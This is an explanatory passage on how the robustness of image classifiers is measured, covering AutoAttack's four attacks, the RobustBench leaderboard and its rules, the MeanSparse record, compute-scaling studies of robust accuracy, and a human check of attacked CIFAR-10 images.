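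$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 rounds, which puts the checkpoints at rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At round 22, the attack cuts the step from 16 levels to 8 if 16 or fewer of the 22 rounds raised the loss. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, the step is down to an eighth of a level by round 93, which is possible because the software works with fractional pixel values. With 1,000 rounds, the checkpoints are ten times further apart, so the attack searches longer with large steps before it makes fine adjustments.

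Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where the version with a fixed step of twice the budget did best. Croce and Hein suggest that steps this large turn PGD into a kind of random search, which depends less on the gradient.

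### A loss that ignores scale

An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit and written z, and converts the scores into probabilities p. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Every term is zero once the computer rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to 0, which is why PGD fails on an overconfident model. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

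$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The top of the fraction is the correct class's lead over its best rival. The bottom is also a difference between scores, so multiplying every score by the same number changes both by the same factor. Adding a constant to every score changes neither. Take a picture of a cat and a model with three classes:

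| Scores for cat, dog and frog | Probability of "cat" | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 70.5% | −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = −0.33 |
| 4000, 3000, 1000 | 100% after rounding | −(4000 − 3000)/(4000 − 1000) = −0.33 |
| 14, 13, 11 | 70.5% | −(14 − 13)/(14 − 11) = −0.33 |

All three rows describe the same decision. In the middle row, the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by about 10^−434, far too little for the computer to represent, so cross-entropy gives no gradient. The ratio loss is unchanged; it is between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the attack succeeds. For example, if the attack moves the scores to 3.5, 3.6 and 1, the loss is 0.1/2.6, or about 0.04.

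Gradients can also vanish in models whose designers did not deliberately scale up the scores. One CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 test classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 41.2% with the ratio loss. Croce and Hein found that dividing this network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective against it.

In these tests, PGD's loss weakened the attack more than its fixed step size did. Averaged over the 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.8% under fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy at its best setting, 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. This comparison makes fixed steps look better than they would in practice, because someone testing a new defence does not know the best setting in advance. For models trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made hardly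 any difference.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). PGD looks for any successful change within the budget, whereas FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model err. In each round it treats the model as linear around the current image, so the boundary between the correct class c and a wrong class l becomes a flat surface. The l-infinity distance to that surface is

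$$d = \frac{|z_l - z_c|}{\|\nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_c\|_1}$$

where the bottom is the sum of the absolute values of the difference between the two gradients. If the scores are 2 apart and that sum is 40, the estimated distance is 0.05, or nearly 13 levels, which is outside a budget of 8. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 turns this into 2,000 divided by 40,000, which is still 0.05, so scale cannot mislead FAB either.

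FAB then moves to a point on the surface close to both the current image and the original, and goes slightly past it. Whenever the model misclassifies the new image, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches again for a smaller change. The user doesn't have to set a step size. FAB also records the size of the smallest successful change for each image, so one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

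*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that needs only the model's scores. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting the colour values in each stripe up or down by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, pushes each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. In AutoAttack, the squares start at 29 by 29 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image and shrink to 4 by 4 over 5,000 tries.

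AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy once, and this attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The ratio-loss attack and FAB instead target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, one at a time. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and nine of 999 on ImageNet. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, the targeted ratio-loss attack, whose loss has a slightly different denominator, beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by more than 12 points.

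### Counting image by image

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model correctly classifies images 1 to 9 of a ten-image test set. One attack makes it misclassify images 1, 2 and 3, and another makes it misclassify images 2, 3, 4 and 5. Alone, the first attack leaves six correct images, a robust accuracy of 60%, and the second leaves five, or 50%. Together they leave only images 6 to 9, so robust accuracy is 40%. Averaging the two scores or taking the lower one would overstate the model's robustness to these attacks.

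*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses 1,024 images to test a face classifier that has a privacy defence. Two versions of Auto-PGD each left 0.9% of the images correctly classified, FAB left 16.9% and Square Attack left 88.8%, but no image was correctly classified under all four attacks.

The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 models at an l-infinity budget of about 8/255. Each figure is the percentage of test images the model classified correctly.

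| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Control of neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
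| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| A new training loss, without adversarial training | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Cross-entropy fails badly on the last model, and FAB finds no adversarial examples on k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack does best. The ratio-loss attack was the most dependable. Across the 49 non-random models in the full test, it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 58 points behind on some model. Counting image by image mattered less than the invented example suggests. The combined score was never more than about two points below that of the best single attack on any of the 49 models, so using several attacks helped mainly by protecting against the complete failure of one.

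### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 non-random models, 48 scored below their published figures. Thirteen fell by more than ten points, including eight that fell by more than 30. The other model scored 0.03 points above its published figure. It had originally been tested with an attack that required far more computation, PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

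Models that Croce and Hein did not consider broken typically lost between two and five percentage points of accuracy. Some of that loss may be noise, because several papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set. The large drops changed the ranking of defences. Two models with published accuracies of 68.7% and 66.9% fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, well below the 44.0% of the much older adversarially trained network in the table's first row. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training.

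Croce and Hein adapted the suite for random defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and had Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness in the model can make its adversarial examples fail. Accuracy under attack was below the published figure in all nine tests of random defences, and by more than ten points in seven of them.

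Croce and Hein could only test defences whose models they could obtain or retrain, and several authors did not reply when asked for a model or could not supply one. It is unknown whether the missing defences were weaker, but a defence that nobody else can run deserves less trust.

### A minimal test treated as a sufficient one

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", but many papers now use it as their main test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes accuracy under AutoAttack as the principal metric in robustness benchmarks, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says the suite is "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

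The appendix to the AutoAttack paper contains a case where the suite is too weak. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack left 20.4% of images correctly classified. When Croce and Hein gave it twice as many tries and ten random restarts, the figure fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack refuted the published figure of 52.4%, but its own figure of 18.5% was still an overestimate. An adaptive attack exposed a much larger overestimate in the re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

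AutoAttack's fixed settings prevent authors from weakening the attack, but they also mean it cannot adapt to the defence. If researchers keep only the ideas that raise the AutoAttack score, some of those ideas will raise it because these four attacks happen to work poorly against them.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a second stage to existing robust models. This stage compares each image with an average for each class, and computes those averages partly from the first stage's predictions on the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can flip a prediction and so shift an average abruptly, which makes gradients unreliable. Wang warns that a naive evaluation would therefore give a false sense of security. He generated adversarial images against two stand-ins, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and tested them on the real model.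 He then ran Square Attack directly on the real model. This adaptive attack is a better test than AutoAttack with default settings, but Wang designed it to test his own defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own creators.

### Shortened versions

Some researchers run less than the minimal test. AutoAttack is slow on robust models because it passes an image to the next attack whenever the previous ones fail, and most images go through all four. To save computing time, Wang left out FAB, used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. He argued that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps, but acknowledged that some borderline images would survive. His scores were about 0.5 points higher than the public leaderboard's for the same models.

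Wang attacked the original and modified models with the same settings, and argues that the comparison between them is therefore unaffected. That is reasonable for his largest gain, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, but less convincing for his smallest, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, which is smaller than the shift. With a sample of 2,500 images, an accuracy near 43% also has a standard error of about one point, though testing both models on the same images reduces the error in the difference.

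Papers may also use the name "AutoAttack" for a shortened version of the suite. *AGFT* (2026), which presents a training method for models that combine images and text, reports AutoAttack results using only the two Auto-PGD attacks. Leaving out the other two would rarely change the results much on ordinary adversarially trained models, but they are the attacks most likely to expose a defence that defeats Auto-PGD. A reader who sees only "AutoAttack" in a results table may therefore wrongly assume that the model was tested against all four.

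### Are the changes too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at the usual budget of 8/255, because changes of that size leave such clear traces that a real system could reject the altered images. They built a detector that breaks each image down into its spatial frequencies, as one might separate a sound into low and high notes. A random forest, a standard statistical classifier, then learns to tell altered images from clean ones.

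Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended networks and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and got past the detector. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but none of its images got past the detector. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, two older attacks that look for small changes, got 53% and 43% of their images through. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's images got through, and at 64 by 64 pixels 4% did. They conclude that results on small pictures may not carry over to practical systems, and that a benchmark this strong may discourage work on useful defences.

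The detector also caught every image from FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, so it was probably detecting the use of the whole l-infinity budget, which is common to FGSM, PGD and most of AutoAttack. An undefended network usually fails after a much smaller change, so using all 8 levels against it leaves more traces than necessary. Lorenz and colleagues did try smaller budgets, and report that AutoAttack still did worse than the other attacks.

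The detector's false alarms weaken the claim about resolution. If the test used equal numbers of clean and altered images, the published scores imply that the detector also rejected about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 34% of clean ImageNet images at 32 pixels, and 39% at 64. It missed fewer attacks at the higher resolution partly because it rejected more images overall. A second detector, which also uses the network's internal activity, provides better evidence for Lorenz and colleagues' claim. On ImageNet it missed about 0.3% of AutoAttack's images at 32 pixels and none at 64, with almost no false alarms.

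The main reply to the objection is that a detector is also a defence, so it must be tested against an attacker who knows about it. AutoAttack is designed only to make the classifier err, and nobody in these experiments changed it to avoid the detector as well. An attacker could add the detector's output to the loss and search for a picture that fools both. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper that Croce and Hein cite. Until someone tries the same against these detectors, their success rates apply only to attackers who don't know about them.

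Lorenz and colleagues make a stronger argument about what the score means. AutoAttack tests whether a harmful change exists within the budget, but a real system may have other checks that would catch it.

### From one budget to a whole curve

AutoAttack also gives a result for only one budget at a time, and models with similar scores at one budget can have very different scores at another. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, one with adversarial examples at an l-infinity budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under 20-step PGD, they scored 73.0% and 75.3% at a budget of 0.1, but 8.4% and 68.2% at 0.2.

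Durgule wanted to know whether the path of a PGD attack reveals a model's robustness. The loss rose in almost the same way on both networks, and he concluded that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But he recorded those curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so similar curves are to be expected. His figures are better evidence that a test at one budget cannot replace a test at another. Durgule also took the flattening of the loss within 20 steps as a sign that the attack had nearly converged. The Auto-PGD experiments cast doubt on this, since PGD with a fixed step often levels off too early.

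*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a curve of accuracy against budget. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change to each image. If the smallest changes found for four images are 3, 5, 9 and 12 levels, robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 2, 50% at 8 and zero at 12. A curve can combine several attacks by using the smallest change that any of them found for each image.

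Scionis and colleagues used a program to choose their combination of attacks. It started with an empty combination and repeatedly gave more computing time to whichever attack improved the results most for the computation it used, measured on 17 models. They compared the final combination with AutoAttack on 13 other models, at the usual budgets. With up to 12,000 passes through the model per image, it did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under l2, and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. Under l-infinity, it did at least as well on only five models and was 0.2 points weaker on average.

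None of the 13 models had been adversarially trained for l2, which makes the l2 result less damaging to AutoAttack. Four of the 17 models used to build the combination had been trained for l2 alone, and on those the two methods' results differed by at most 0.1 points. Six years after its publication, AutoAttack was still close to the strongest known attacks on adversarially trained models tested under the distance they were trained for.

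Rankings were less stable than scores. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under l-infinity. Rankings also depended on the choice of distance. The best CIFAR-10 model under l-infinity was in the bottom half under every other distance they tried. They therefore rank models by the area under the whole curve, which avoids choosing one budget but gives weight to budgets a particular user may not care about. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

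Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' combination relies on gradients, a weakness that AutoAttack was designed to avoid. They acknowledge that the combination cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did the most damage to the k-winners-take-all defence. They say that black-box attacks could be added to their method.

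## RobustBench, the public leaderboard

RobustBench is a website that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues set it up in 2020, when more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had already been written and it was often unclear which defences worked. They themselves run AutoAttack on the submitted models, at a fixed budget. The longest list ranks CIFAR-10 models under an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Other lists cover the l2 distance, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and images with fog, blur and other natural damage not caused by an attacker.

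### Earlier comparisons

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, hosted contests in 2017 and 2018 to find the most robust models. Each had a deadline, so its results could only reflect the best defences of that year.

DEEPSEC, a later benchmark, tested many combinations of attacks and defences but averaged the results over attacks, which overstates robustness. Critics also objected that it tested models under threat models they had not been trained for and used some perturbations that were far too large.

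RobustML was a website where authors posted claims of robustness and outsiders posted attempts to refute them. Its organisers required no standard attack, and outsiders contributed too rarely to keep it current.

RobustBench combines a compulsory standard test, AutoAttack, with the outside attacks that RobustML relied on. Next to each model's AutoAttack score, the site gives the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for that model. The two figures usually differ very little. The top model of 2021 had 66.58% and 66.56%. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers can keep private. Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it with a similar amount of computation.

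Most of the models on RobustBench are also available for download in a collection called the Model Zoo. Previously, researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained networks, one of them from Mądry and colleagues. By 2021 the best and second-best attacks on that network were only 0.03 points apart, so researchers could no longer use it to tell which of two good attacks was better.

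### What the rules exclude

The leaderboard accepts a model only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it uses no randomness, and it does not run an optimization loop while classifying an image. These rules are meant to keep out models that rely on gradient masking.

The rule about gradients excludes designs such as thermometer encoding. AutoAttack would have to rely on Square Attack against these designs, and Square Attack is weaker than a working gradient attack. An attack using a smooth substitute broke thermometer encoding, but a fixed test cannot include this method because someone has to choose a substitute for each defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone, so the rule excludes little of value.

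A random model may answer differently each time it sees the same image, so robust accuracy needs a new definition, and averaging the gradients does not always produce a strong attack. Banning randomness would have kept out "Ensemble everything everywhere", whose robustness AutoAttack greatly overestimated. But this ban has a more serious drawback, because it also keeps out randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that its answer is robust. RobustBench's maintainers acknowledge that defences with such proofs are an exception to the usual pattern. RobustBench accepts provably robust models that don't use randomness, and its CIFAR-10 list has at least one.

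The ban on optimization loops excludes defences like Defense-GAN and newer methods that adapt the model to the test images as they arrive. Attackers usually have to design a loss by hand for each of these defences. In 2021 Croce and colleagues suggested a standard test for such adaptive models as a possible next step.

The RobustBench paper acknowledges that the entry rules may bias the leaderboard, but it puts reliable scores ahead of openness to every idea. The ranking is therefore useful for comparing ordinary deterministic networks. Its top entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, but this does not show that adversarial training beats the methods the rules exclude.

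The rules also do not exclude all gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a fully differentiable component in front that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, but a better attack could break them completely.

### The warning flag

The k-winners-take-all defence qualified for the leaderboard because its gradients, though misleading, are not zero. AutoAttack cut its robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.5%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, a black-box attack that ran after the gradient attacks had finished. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues listed a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a warning sign. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

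They then built the check into AutoAttack, which prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks (20 images in a test set of 10,000). The leaderboard marks such scores as potentially unreliable. In 2021, k-winners-take-all was the only model with this mark. The warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds on images where the other attacks fail, so a defence that hampers all four attacks does not trigger it.

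### How the record rose

Under AutoAttack, the best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to more than 70% in 2023. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest figure so far, 75.28%.

| Year of the model | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra photographs without labels |
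| 2020 | 65.87% | Extra photographs and a much larger network |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Better ways of varying the training images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Training images from a better image generator |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A redesigned network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | A larger network and 500 million training samples |
| 2024 | 75.28% | A filter added after training (MeanSparse) |

Related models in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software help to separate these causes. The 2020 record holder was a WideResNet-70-16, a network with 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. This design scored 65.87% with extra photographs and 57.14% without them, so the photographs added nearly nine points. A network with 28 layers, each 10 times the basic width, scored 62.76% with the extra photographs, so the larger size added about three points.

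Generated images later replaced the extra photographs. In 2021 a WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20% with generated images, compared with 66.56% with extra photographs. Two years later, better generators reversed this. With the new images, the 70-layer network reached 70.69%, and even the smaller 28-layer network reached 67.31%. A later redesign of the network added only 0.4 points.

Data probably matters so much because these networks are far more robust on the images they trained on than on new ones. When Amini and colleagues attacked the 71.07% model using Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, it classified 93.4% of the training images correctly, but only 73.9% of the test images.

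### MeanSparse and its missing test

MeanSparse modifies a model that has already been through adversarial training. Each layer of an image network produces grids of numbers called channels. Amini and colleagues passed the training set through the finished network once, and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. Before every activation function, the nonlinear step in a layer, they then inserted a filter that replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

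$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and α set to 0.25, the values 1.8 and 2.2 both become 2, while 2.3 stays as it is. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about what is in the picture, but that an attacker can exploit them. They tried several values of α and chose the one that gave the most robustness while hardly affecting clean accuracy. The record model's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points. Gains on three other RobustBench lists were between 2.1 and 2.6 points.

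The filter's output is flat around the mean, so the gradient there is zero, as it is on the steps of thermometer encoding. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients and that this can explain its gains against white-box attacks. To show that some of the robustness was real, they ran a black-box attack and an adaptive attack on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network.

| Attack on the ResNet-18 | Accuracy without MeanSparse | Accuracy with MeanSparse (α = 0.20) |
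|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, both losses | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| Square Attack | 57.4% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Adaptive version of PGD | 51.6% | 53.6% |

Square Attack is much weaker than Auto-PGD on this network, so a gain against it is poor evidence about the true robust accuracy. The adaptive attack is PGD with a penalty for disturbing the values that the filter would block, which steers it towards changes that get past the filter. But its gradient through the flat region is still zero. The method that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding would be simple to apply here. The attacker would leave the filter out only when computing the gradient, and could then see when it helps to push a value out of the flat region, which the penalty discourages. An attacker could also prepare images against the original network, which is public, and try them on the modified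 one. The adaptive test used neither method, and Amini and colleagues did not run it on the record model.

The model list distributed with RobustBench suggests that a better attack would have removed the gain. It gives 73.10% for the MeanSparse version of the record model, compared with 73.71% for the original, and 68.94% for MeanSparse applied to the 71.07% model. The list does not explain these figures, but for the leading models of 2021 it shows the lowest known accuracy instead of the AutoAttack score, so someone probably attacked the MeanSparse models with a stronger method. This would also explain why *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an audit that used the leaderboard's AutoAttack scores, still gave 75.28% in July 2026.

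If the original models did not face the same stronger attack, the comparison doesn't show that MeanSparse did harm. But there is no longer good evidence that it helped, and 73.71% is the better-supported record. The warning flag would probably have missed the problem. On the ResNet-18, Square Attack left about ten points more accuracy than Auto-PGD, the opposite of the pattern that triggers the flag.

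### What more computing power buys

The record of 73.71% came from one of two studies of how far larger networks and more training could raise the score. The earlier, smaller study was *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Three of the six researchers had also helped create RobustBench. The team trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, which took more than 10,000 graphics-processor hours. The models came in four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters, and differed in training loss, activation function, length of training and number of attack steps. Some were also trained on a million generated images.

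To find out which choices mattered, Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 70% of the runs, and it predicted the AutoAttack scores of the rest well. The most useful predictors were the use of generated images, the training loss and the size of the network. The choice of loss and averaging the network's parameters during training made a large difference in runs without generated images. They mattered less in runs that used generated images, where size mattered more, which fits the history of the leaderboard.

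They then divided the runs into 19 ranges of training cost, took the best score in each, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

FLOPs here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Using ten times as many operations multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a model at 65% would rise to about 66.5%. Because the published exponent is rounded, the real gain could be anything from just under one point to just over two. Carbon emissions grow almost in proportion to the operations, with an exponent of 0.95.

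The curve fits moderately well, explaining about three quarters of the variation, but it covers only two orders of magnitude. The study used at most a million generated images, so much of the extra computing power went into larger networks and longer training on limited data. The curve may therefore understate what more computing power can achieve when the amount of data also grows.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the data as well. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also used seven versions of the images of different quality, most of them made by running the same generator for more or fewer steps. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their main formula for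 the loss was

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. B and E depend on image quality, and the other constants are the same for all runs. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula on some image sets, and it accurately predicted the loss on two others.

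By this formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more data scored 71.59%, while the older network, with 267 million parameters, scored 70.69%. The new record holder was larger than both and took over 10^21 operations to train. Its 500 million training samples were drawn from 300 million generated images and CIFAR-10's 50,000 original training photographs.

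The formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would require about 10^30 operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used to train the record model.

An extrapolation this long cannot be precise. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted the data with a simple power law, which has no E term and so no floor on the loss. For one set of images, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, below the floor of 0.55 or 0.56 that their other two formulas gave for the same images. The ceiling thus depends partly on the choice of formula. Both studies also concluded that large further gains would take an extremely large amount of compute with current methods, and this conclusion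 has much better support.

### What people see at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked images to see whether they explained the ceiling. Their record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled all 2,629 attacked versions. The three people also rated their confidence as low or high, and afterwards labelled the originals.

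On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Assuming they would also recognise every attacked image that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. They would therefore disagree with the original label on almost a tenth of the attacked images.

Only part of this disagreement comes from the attack, because many of the images that a good model gets wrong were hard to begin with. Accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, so the three people must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals too. On these figures, the attack accounts for about six of the 9.5 points of human error.

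Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter test to identify images the attack had spoiled. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest no longer showed anything recognisable. Removing all 727 raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

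The corrected score is biased in this model's favor, because every removed image was one it had misclassified. An attack on another model would change the same photographs differently, so different images would have to be removed. The panel was also small, and its three members were colleagues with a stake in the result. Bartoldson et al. put some of the images online so that others could label them.

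Even so, 727 images are far better evidence than the two that Fort showed to a lecture audience, and they undermine an assumption behind the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues chose budgets that should leave the correct label unchanged, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks on a strong model change it for roughly 7% of the test set. To get a perfect score, a model would have to give the original label even to pictures in which people see something else. The highest sensible score is therefore somewhere above 90%, and a half-point difference between two leading models is small compared with the share of test images whose labels have become doubtful.

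This does not explain most of the model's errors, since 1,902 of its 2,629 failures were on images that still matched their labels. The result also may not apply to the ImageNet list, which has larger images and half the budget. A smaller budget on CIFAR-10 would keep more labels correct, but it would also make the test easier. Another option is to test many budgets, as in MultiRobustBench, a separate leaderboard that ranks CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each.

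### No new entries since 2024

Bunzel's audit found 186 robust models across four RobustBench lists, and none was newer than 2024. Since 2021, the main CIFAR-10 list had grown from 63 entries to 98, the ImageNet list from 6 to 30, and the l2 list from 18 to 20.

New entries slowed for years before they stopped. The list that comes with the software has 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for the main threat model. Judging by the years in their names, 21 date from 2020, 25 from 2021, 10 from 2022, and 7 each from 2023 and 2024.

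Work on the software also seems to have stopped soon afterwards. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the last change to the code was on 31 March 2025 and the last release on 11 April. When the index last checked, in late summer 2025, the maintainers had not archived the project. The newest announcement in the software's documentation is from May 2022. In mid-2025, the introduction to the RobustBench site still described an up-to-date leaderboard of "120+ models", although the lists had long exceeded that number. The site also had no list for attacks that change only a few pixels, although Croce and colleagues had suggested adding one in 2021.

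Most likely, few people were submitting models. Authors submit a model by opening an issue in the code repository, and only six issues were open in 2025, so a backlog is unlikely. Research on robust image classifiers continued, however. Wang, for example, published an add-on for existing robust models in 2026.

One plausible reason is the computation required. Beating the CIFAR-10 record now means competing with a model that a team at a US national laboratory trained using more than 10^21 operations, on a dataset of tiny images. Another plausible reason is that the rules exclude defences that use randomness or search for a clean image before classifying. Some researchers have also moved on to attacks on language models. The available evidence doesn't show how much each of these reasons matters.

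A record that has stood since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that robustness has reached its limit, because a better model may exist that nobody has submitted. The lack of new entries also makes the existing scores less reliable over time. Each score is an upper bound on a model's robustness that a better attack could lower, as probably happened to MeanSparse, and the bounds only become tighter if people keep attacking the models and recording the results.

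Researchers still use the collection to test new attacks and tools. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that changes only a few pixels, and tests it on models including nine CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models from RobustBench. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests an automated evaluation program on ten CIFAR-10 models. It describes the 70.69% model from 2023 as the state of the art, although the list had contained a 73.71% model since 2024. If the collection stays as it is, new attacks may gradually become specialised to its models. Croce and colleagues created the collection to solve this same problem when researchers had only two models.

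## What 186 robust models lose on ordinary images

MeanSparse, the record model on RobustBench's main list, classifies 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The leaderboard shows this figure next to the robust accuracy, but it gives no score for an undefended model with the same architecture, and papers on robust models rarely do. Readers therefore cannot tell how much clean accuracy was lost in making the model robust. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists with that of undefended, or "vanilla", models.

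The result depends heavily on which undefended model the robust model is compared with, so Bunzel used four references. The first two are the best and median scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. The third is the best score published up to the year of the robust model. The fourth is the score of an undefended model with the same or a similar network architecture. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

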